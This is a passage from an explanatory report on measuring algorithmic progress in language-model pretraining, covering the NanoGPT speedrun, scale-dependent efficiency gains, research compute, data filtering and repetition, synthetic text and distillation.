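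The estimate also depends on whether progress is measured by loss or by benchmark scores. Better post-training and longer reasoning at run time can both raise a score a great deal without changing the pretraining compute, which is generally the only compute in MIRI's data. Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, a reasoning model, outscored the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a saving of about 40-fold per year. It also cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. But the base models had similar scores, so reasoning does not explain the entire saving.

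Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, debated the result with Scher online. Shah argued that the method overstates progress because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and because test questions leak into the training text. But he agreed that three times a year was too low for catch-up. Scher guessed that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year after its release would take 20 times less compute, and Shah guessed about 13 times less. They disagreed more about how much of that reduction to call algorithmic progress.

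After reviewing these estimates, Epoch AI's author settled on ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. In one of the survey's clearer comparisons, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad exam, which suggests a rate of two to five times a year. "Several times a year" is a fair summary of the evidence. A more exact number would depend on whether the question is about catch-up or the frontier.

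### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun avoids many of these difficulties. Contestants train a small language model on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The baseline is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Because the target and the hardware stay fixed, nobody has to guess how much compute a company used, and a better score can't come from training for a particular exam. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026.

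| Date | Time to reach a loss of 3.28 |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 85.56 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds |

The first three times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and the March 2026 time from METR. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes the May record, which three students in a Yale class set by adding an adjustable gate to part of the network. The change let them drop 30 training steps and saved 0.6 seconds. For the latest time, Wang (2026) reported on social media that an "AI-for-AI" project by a group called Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

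The time has fallen 35-fold in a little over two years, but most of that came at the start, when it fell 15-fold from 45 minutes to 3. Since January 2025 the record has improved 2.3-fold in 17 months, or about 1.8 times a year. METR regards the contributions from January 2025 onwards as mostly original, so the later rate is a better guide to how fast people find new methods for this task. It is slower than every estimate in the earlier table except the speculative correction. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labour, worth roughly $2,500.

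Training time also depends on more than algorithms. One record-setting change was to do part of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster. This shortens training without reducing the number of operations, so the fall in training time probably overstates the compute-equivalent gain. A separate track is scored by training steps instead and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into parameter updates. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks and reached 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human result of 2,990.

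The contest's records leave out the ideas that failed, and METR cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters probably looks very different from training one with more than 100 billion. Some of the methods have still spread beyond the contest. For example, other developers have widely adopted Muon, an optimizer that a contributor invented for the speedrun.

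## Whether algorithmic gains themselves depend on scale

The speedrun shows how much compute a new method saves on a model with 124 million parameters. In a run a million times larger, the method might save the same fraction of compute, or a much larger or smaller one. Most estimates of yearly algorithmic progress are based on the assumption that the fraction stays the same.

If the fraction changes, a single number no longer describes the method. The compute-equivalent gain is then scale-dependent: it is a function, f(C), that rises or falls with the compute C that the old method uses. If the most important gains rise steeply with C, the claim that methods help only at scale is nearly true, and some of the progress that researchers credit to new ideas came from larger runs of old ones.

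### Small gains, one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They started with experiments called ablations. In each, they replaced one part of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach.

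| Older part | Newer part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after each block | Normalisation before each block | 1.87 |
| SGD optimizer | AdamW optimizer | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

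Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass through the network, which keeps training stable. Position encoding marks each token's place in the passage. An activation function is a simple formula that each layer applies to its results. A learning-rate schedule sets the size of the parameter updates at each point in training.

None of these changes alone doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. The team put four older parts back at once to make a "Retro" transformer, similar to the 2017 original. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. Compared with an LSTM, the older recurrent design, it would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9. Both measured figures come from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Individual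 training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9, which are still below the predictions.

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may perform worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so testing each old part this way would overstate how much each new part had contributed. For the same reason, multiplying the savings from a list of published improvements usually overstates their combined effect.

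The team could not easily test three other improvements, so it took rough figures from the literature: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. (A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, whereas an ordinary, "dense" model uses every parameter.) Including these brings the total gain for small runs to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is almost 300 times as large.

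### The transformer's widening lead

To look for the missing gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

reducible loss = A/C^α

The exponent α determines how quickly each design improves with compute.

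| Design | Exponent α | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the components that differ between them save a similar fraction of compute at every size tested. The same was true of the two optimizers. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as runs grow. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

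The team then extended these curves to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which it took as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with a transformer sized according to Kaplan's advice gives a 352-fold gain. Switching to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text gives another factor of 3.7, and everything else gives 2.6, for a total of about 3,360 after allowing for rounding. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which attributes 88% of the gain to the first two changes. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, better tokenizers, an error in the exponents or many small inventions could each explain part of the difference.

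### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM about 10¹⁷, by the usual rule of 6 × N × D, so the extrapolation covers a factor of roughly 100,000 in compute. Even the 29-fold lead seems to require some extrapolation, since the fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4.

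Over such a distance, a small error in the exponents greatly changes the total. The team recalculated it with the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger. If the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the coefficient A stays fixed instead, the total ranges from 17 to more than 2 million, although the curves then no longer match the losses the team measured. The same two changes account for most of the gain in every case, so that result is much more robust than the figure of 3,360.

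The LSTM is another weak point, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs and found that one LSTM layer worked better than two at these sizes, but they accept that more extensive tuning might give the LSTM a steeper curve. SGD likewise seemed inherently worse than Adam for training transformers until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap. If something similar happened with LSTMs, the transformer's lead at large scale would shrink, perhaps considerably.

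Epoch AI called the evidence in the paper's first version suggestive but not a "slam-dunk argument". One of its objections was that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that grow with the size of the training run cannot explain this improvement, and Epoch AI thought better data was a more likely cause.

Other evidence suggests that the 88% share is too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that a mixture of experts gives the same twofold saving at any size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies in which the saving keeps growing with compute. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold saving at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the saving, but if either is right that it grows with compute, mixture of experts is a third major improvement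 that depends on scale.

### A smaller test with mixed results

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed sorting advances by how their benefits change with scale. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps small and large training runs by a similar amount, and compute-dependent if it helps large runs a lot but helps small ones little or even harms them. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent and estimated its gain at between 20 and 50, based on the translation results in the original transformer paper.

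They then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time. Several of the methods alter attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the ones before it.

| Method | Predicted type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
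| Both, plus FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their classification. The two compute-dependent methods were less harmful in the larger model, but neither produced a gain. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half. If that decline continued, these methods would help little in a large run, which is also a form of scale dependence. Two model sizes only a factor of two apart can't establish either trend.

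The result for sparse attention is also puzzling. In the larger model, it reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54) in the same number of training steps, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the study's definition. The experiment is better evidence that gains can change with model size than that the methods fall clearly into two groups.

### Progress that depends on the reference method

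Scale dependence causes a further problem for anyone who wants to measure a yearly rate. Suppose that an old method and a new method follow these invented laws:

- Old method: reducible loss = 2/C^0.05
- New method: reducible loss = 2/C^0.075

Here C is training compute, measured in multiples of a small run at which the two methods do equally well. To match the new method at compute C, the old method needs compute X such that X^0.05 = C^0.075, so X = C^1.5. The new method's gain is C^1.5 divided by C, or the square root of C.

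Now suppose that a company adopts the new method in year 0 and never improves it, but quadruples its training compute every year.

| Year | Compute used | Compute the old method would need | Gain over the old method | Gain over the year-0 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 512 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 4,096 | 16 | 1 |

An analyst will find that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year if each model is compared with the old method, but will find no progress if each is compared with the company's method in year 0. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the company's researchers need not have improved its algorithms at all during the four years.

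In a more realistic example, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, built the same way each year. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their gain over dense transformers stays at a factor of 2. A high rate measured against an old baseline therefore doesn't show that anyone is still finding better methods.

The choice also greatly affects estimates of past progress. The first version of the paper, as Forethought summarises it, projected a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 for models whose compute followed the historical trend, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold and the doubling time was about 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM, so an estimate that starts after that change would show much slower progress at fixed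 compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the problem is much smaller when the reference method is recent, as in the figures that AI companies calculate for themselves. (A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems keep improving AI algorithms without needing more computers.) In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. From the scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms, the company calculates that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The apparent gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.

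Part of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger. To exclude that part, the company can train a model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5. In that case, the first method overestimated the gain by only about a third, because compute had just tripled between the two measurements.

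The exponents from the MIT experiments suggest that this is a reasonable size for the error, since they imply that tripling the compute increases the transformer's lead over the LSTM by a factor of about 1.5. Inventions as scale-dependent as the transformer are rare, so the error should be smaller in most years. The argument depends on Davidson's guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right. It also doesn't apply to estimates that span a decade, during which compute grew about a million-fold.

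### Whether finding new algorithms takes compute

A company that measures its gains at fixed compute may still have needed more compute to find the new algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments and compute for training the final model as separate possible bottlenecks.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used in the experiments behind 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, including innovations from the models' predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the estimated compute for every model trained in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the speed of the hardware.

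The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, roughly 1/15,000 of the compute for Chinchilla. The hypothetical laboratory with 2012 computers, which had 10¹⁹ FLOP a month, could have done the same amount of arithmetic in four months. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and the researchers only had to check that the speed improved. Some of these did need many chips at once, such as ZeRO, which spreads a model across machines.

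Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. About half would still have been possible with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with hardware no faster than eight H100 chips. The true share might be higher, because researchers facing such a limit would have used their compute more carefully.

This is good evidence that inventing useful methods did not require large data centres. But the estimates leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on and later tests at larger scale, all of which can take more compute than the published experiments. The count also gives every innovation equal weight. The transformer easily fits within the eight-chip limit, but finding the Chinchilla ratio took more compute, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some with billions of parameters.

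Experiments to develop new algorithms are also using more compute. Among innovations that used a significant amount, the amount rose 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The computing power a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips alone do not explain the increase. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation of this kind would take 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Chinchilla's training run. New ideas may have become harder to find with small experiments, or researchers may just use whatever computing power they have.

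Henry Josephson, who co-wrote *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, prefers the first explanation. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he argued that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate because they look unpromising in small tests. The transformer fits this argument poorly, since on the translation tasks in its original paper it beat the best earlier system with less than a twentieth of the training compute. His argument works better for methods that make small models worse, because researchers who try such a method on a small model will probably abandon it, and nobody knows how many good ideas have been lost this way.

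Josephson also reports Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. On this view, a laboratory doesn't need to test every idea at full size, but its experiments must be large enough to show how the gain changes with scale.

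Economists put the question in terms of substitution: can a company with too little compute make up for it with more or better researchers? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and estimated the equation

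ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute. The number σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company will use about 2% more compute per employee. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough extra research labour can make up for limited compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually have little to do but wait for experiments. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

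The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. The second was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make researchers and compute nearly perfect complements.

The two estimates use the same data but define the input differently. The first uses research compute, measured in FLOP, and the second uses the number of near-frontier experiments this compute can support. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. In the first estimate, companies therefore buy more of an input as it gets cheaper, as one would expect if compute and labor were substitutes. In the second, they spend a growing share of their money on an input whose price is rising, as one would expect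 if experiments and labor were complements.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In their data, therefore, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be "badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate uses better data, but if it described the companies correctly, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the answer.

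*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that controlled experiments are the best way forward because experts disagree so widely. Observing a single company more closely would not be enough if its compute keeps growing. When METR found in 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, sceptics cited in *Iron Makes Iron* pointed out that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster.

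Some large algorithmic gains in pretraining loss do not require scale. The modern transformer is 7.9 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM even in tiny runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the laboratory that invented the transformer needed only a modest amount of compute to do so. However, a few of the most important methods probably help much more in large runs than in small ones. If so, a company whose compute stopped growing would keep its existing efficiency gains and could still find new ones, but the gains from its existing methods would no longer grow each year without further work.

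## Better data in place of more data

The Chinchilla formula measures data only by the number of tokens, so a page of spam lowers the predicted loss as much as a page of an encyclopedia. A developer who can't afford a larger training run can often get a more capable model by choosing better text. Developers also repeat good text, have models write more of it, and train small models on the outputs of large ones. Some of these methods save compute. Others use extra compute to make up for a shortage of text, or shift the compute to another model.

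### Choosing which examples to keep

More data brings diminishing returns partly because most new examples resemble ones the model has already learned from. Someone trying to draw the border between two countries by asking which country various towns belong to would have a similar problem. After the first few answers, most randomly chosen towns would add almost nothing because they are far from the border, while a town close to it would be much more informative.

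In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this idea for the perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random points, and a "student" tries to recover the teacher's boundary. With P randomly chosen examples, the student's error is proportional to 1/P, so halving the error takes twice as many examples. Keeping only the examples nearest the boundary works better. If the fraction kept is fixed, the error falls quickly at first but then slows to 1/P again. If the fraction shrinks as the pool of examples grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number kept, so each halving takes roughly the same number of additional examples. Selection reduces the number of examples needed for training but not the number that must be collected, because stricter selection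 requires a larger pool.

The result also depends on an accurate ranking. The student has no access to the true boundary, so it ranks examples by their distance from a rough guess. If the guess is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit, and the power law returns. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. With a small pool, keeping the easy examples works better, because the student must first learn roughly where the boundary lies.

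In experiments with image networks, Sorscher and colleagues saw errors fall faster than a power law. But on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, even with the best rankings. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argued that methods that score each example generally fail when they keep 30% or less of the data, which is where the largest gains should be. Selecting data can beat the power law in principle, but none of these researchers had a ranking good enough to do it at scale.

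### Filtering web pages

Sorscher and colleagues noted that people had already removed many uninformative pictures from ImageNet. Raw web text is much messier, so even a crude filter can help a lot. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested filters on 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They fixed the model design and training procedure at each of five scales, so that differences in results would come from the choice of text.

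The best filter was a simple classifier that scores a page by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. The team trained it to distinguish random web pages from two kinds of good example: answers to instructions, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. This worked better than asking a language model whether each page was useful. Using Wikipedia, books and similar sources as the good examples instead lowered the average score on a core set of tasks from 41.0 to 37.5.

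The next table compares models trained on the filtered text, called DCLM-Baseline, with three others. The compute figures use the usual rule, 6 × N × D.

| Model and training text | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 37.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 50.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.8% |
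| 7 billion parameters, DCLM-Baseline plus code and mathematics | 2.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 63.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.2% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because only the text differs. FineWeb-Edu was already filtered, so the gain over unfiltered text would be larger. In the best-known result, the 2.6-trillion-token model came close to Llama 3 with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta trained Llama 3 far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, where extra text helps little. The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for Llama 3 and 2.01 for the smaller run, so better text had only a small gap to close.

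Test questions in the training text could also have raised the scores. To check, Li and colleagues removed the training text they could detect that overlapped with MMLU or with HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and trained again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% and the HellaSwag score from 77.9% to 78.4%, so leaked questions probably don't explain the gain.

The filter may also suit these particular tests, which is harder to rule out. The team chose it by its benchmark scores, and the examples of good text used to train it are mostly questions with clear answers, much like the tests. They acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline did less well on code and mathematics. A filter that raises test scores may therefore weaken other abilities that nobody measured.

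### Repeating text, and why the best filter depends on compute

Strict filtering leaves less text, so a long enough training run has to repeat it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how much repetition raises loss. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained for one pass over 178 billion different tokens.

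They replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − exp(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant R\*, estimated at about 15, determines how quickly repeats lose their value. Four passes over the same text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen passes are worth as much as one pass over about 10.5 times as much. However many passes are made, they are never worth more than one pass over 16 times as much fresh text.

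In Li and colleagues' contest, the pool of web pages grew with the size of the training run. Filters ranked fairly consistently across scales, and results at 400 million and 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84, but this doesn't show which filter is best when the pool is fixed. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) criticised earlier methods for choosing how strictly to filter without considering how much compute the developer would use. It instead fits a separate scaling law to text of each quality and uses these laws to predict how mixtures of the text will perform.

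An invented example shows why the threshold should change. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens and a strict filter keeps the best 100 billion. Suppose also that each kept token is worth two average ones, and that repeats lose value according to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

| Tokens read in training | Passes over filtered text | Worth of filtered text, in average tokens | Worth of all the text, in average tokens |
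|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 2 | 0.39 trillion | 0.20 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 1.55 trillion | 1.00 trillion |
| 4 trillion | 40 | 2.98 trillion | 3.72 trillion |

The strict filter nearly doubles the value of the small run, but a weaker filter or none would be better in the largest run. A filter that works well in small experiments can therefore be too strict for a large run.

The 2023 formula is also too kind to heavy repetition, since it allows repeats to become useless but never harmful. In practice, models eventually overfit, which means that they memorise the training text and get worse on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, but their formula doesn't include it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for it:

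L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The third term gives repeated text the same benefit as fresh text. The fourth reduces that benefit by an amount that grows with the number of repeats and with the model's size relative to its text. P is a constant fitted to the results.

Lovelace and colleagues tested a more detailed version of this law with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They trained the model that was optimal under the 2023 law, with 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, and the one that was optimal under their own law, with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model reached a lower perplexity, 17.7 compared with 19.3. The advice to prefer small models and many passes therefore looks out of date, at least in experiments of this size.

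### Using extra compute to make up for limited text

A developer may still have spare compute after three or four passes over the available text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) pointed out that pretraining compute was growing about fourfold a year, while web text was growing by 3%. They asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute.

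Under the usual approach, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes through the data for each. The main remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update and so makes memorising harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss kept falling as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues later found that a tenfold increase in weight decay reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

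Kim and colleagues then trained several models from different random starting points and combined their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model may learn different useful patterns from the same text, so the ensemble can predict better than any single member. By extrapolation, they estimated that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the usual approach. The usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. Without extrapolating to infinity, an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched the usual approach trained on 3.75 times as much text.

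This method saves text by using far more compute. At the Chinchilla ratio, 200 million tokens would suit a model with 10 million parameters. Training five models with 1.4 billion parameters for eight passes each takes 5,600 times as many operations as training that smaller model for one pass. The method is useful to a company with spare chips and little text, but not to one that wants to avoid a larger training run.

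The size of the gain also depends on how well researchers tune the method they compare against. Stronger weight decay alone accounted for a gain of 2.29 in Kim and colleagues' estimate. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared standard models with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting from left to right. With ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 on repeated text, against 3.88 for a standard model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the standard model's was 3.42, so most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from poor tuning of the standard model.

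Xu and colleagues trained standard models on both the original text and copies with some tokens hidden. They estimated that adding the copies helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The method also required more computation at every step.

### Text written by models

Another response to limited text is to have a model write more. Microsoft popularized the idea in 2023 with its phi models, small models trained on textbook-style lessons written by a larger one. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the later Phi-3 scored 69.9% on the MMLU exam, above the slightly larger Llama 3. But textbooks and their exercises resemble exam questions, so a high exam score alone doesn't show that such text is better for other tasks.

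A much larger test from Meta, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), compared web text, rephrased web text, generated textbooks and mixtures of them across more than 1,000 models.

- Rephrased text alone was no faster than ordinary web text.
- A mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large.
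- Textbook-style text alone gave a notably higher loss on many kinds of text, especially when the data budget was small.
- Models larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better training text.

These results support using generated text as a supplement, not a replacement. They also suggest that the phi approach succeeded partly because its lessons matched the tests well.

The speed-up of 5 to 10 times doesn't include the compute used to write the new text. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations to read each token of an original page and the same to write each token of the new version. If a third of the training text is new, writing it takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ operations per training token, while training a 1-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10⁹. The writing would then use almost twice as much compute as the training, which would reduce a fivefold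 speed-up to less than twofold. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the writing adds only about 2.5% to the training compute. The added compute per model can also be small for small models if many of them train on the same text.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small model, called the student, learns from a large one, called the teacher. The student may train on text the teacher wrote or on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than the text alone. For example, after "Birds can", the training text supplies only "fly", while the teacher might give "fly" 80%, "sing" 10% and "swim" 3%. The student learns from one sentence that all three are possible and roughly how likely each is.

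*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted formulas to 73 ordinary training runs and 697 distillation runs. Given ten times the compute, the best choice for ordinary training was to use 3.3 times as many parameters and 3.1 times as many tokens. For students, the models trained by distillation, it was 4.6 times as many parameters and 2.2 times as many tokens. As students grow, they need less additional text than ordinary models do.

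As with DistilBERT, the saving depends on not counting the teacher. One example is a student with 1 billion parameters that learns from a Chinchilla-sized teacher's probabilities on 200 billion tokens.

| Step | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

The student's own training is about 0.2% of the total. It makes sense to ignore the first row if the teacher already exists and serves many students, but somebody still had to pay for that large run.

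Distillation can sometimes improve a model without a stronger single model to learn from. Kim and colleagues used eight 300-million-parameter models as a combined teacher, then trained a new model of that size on a mixture of the original text and text the teacher had written. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the combined teacher and 3.57 for the best ordinarily trained single model. It kept 83% of the teacher's improvement over that single model, with an eighth of the teacher's parameters.

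More surprisingly, a student also outperformed a single teacher of its own size, reaching a loss close to 3.43, even though the process added no new information about the world. One explanation is that the student combines what the teacher learned from the text with what it learns itself from a different random start. Other researchers have found that models get worse when they train on model-written text, and Kim and colleagues attributed their success to keeping the real text in the mixture.

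### How much "algorithmic" progress comes from data

Estimates of "algorithmic progress" usually include every gain that added compute can't explain, even gains from better data, so Epoch AI calls the term "a bit of a misnomer." *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that better data accounts for most of the recent gains. Beren's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which far outperforms Llama 2 with a nearly identical architecture. He attributes the difference to training data that is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

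*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small version of that experiment. It combined a public model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text improved performance as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and better designs improved it as much as multiplying compute by 3.7.

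At the reported joint rate of 1.57 times a year, the two gains together come to a factor of about 15 over six years, not the 44 that multiplying them would give. Data contributes more whichever gain is counted first. New designs add a factor of only about 1.25 after the data improvements, while better data still adds a factor of about 4 after the new designs.

The result may not hold for large models. The experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it doesn't measure the gains from the transformer itself, the invention whose benefits seem to grow most with scale. Its runs are also too small to show the value of designs that keep very large runs stable, or to use up a strictly filtered dataset, as a frontier run could.

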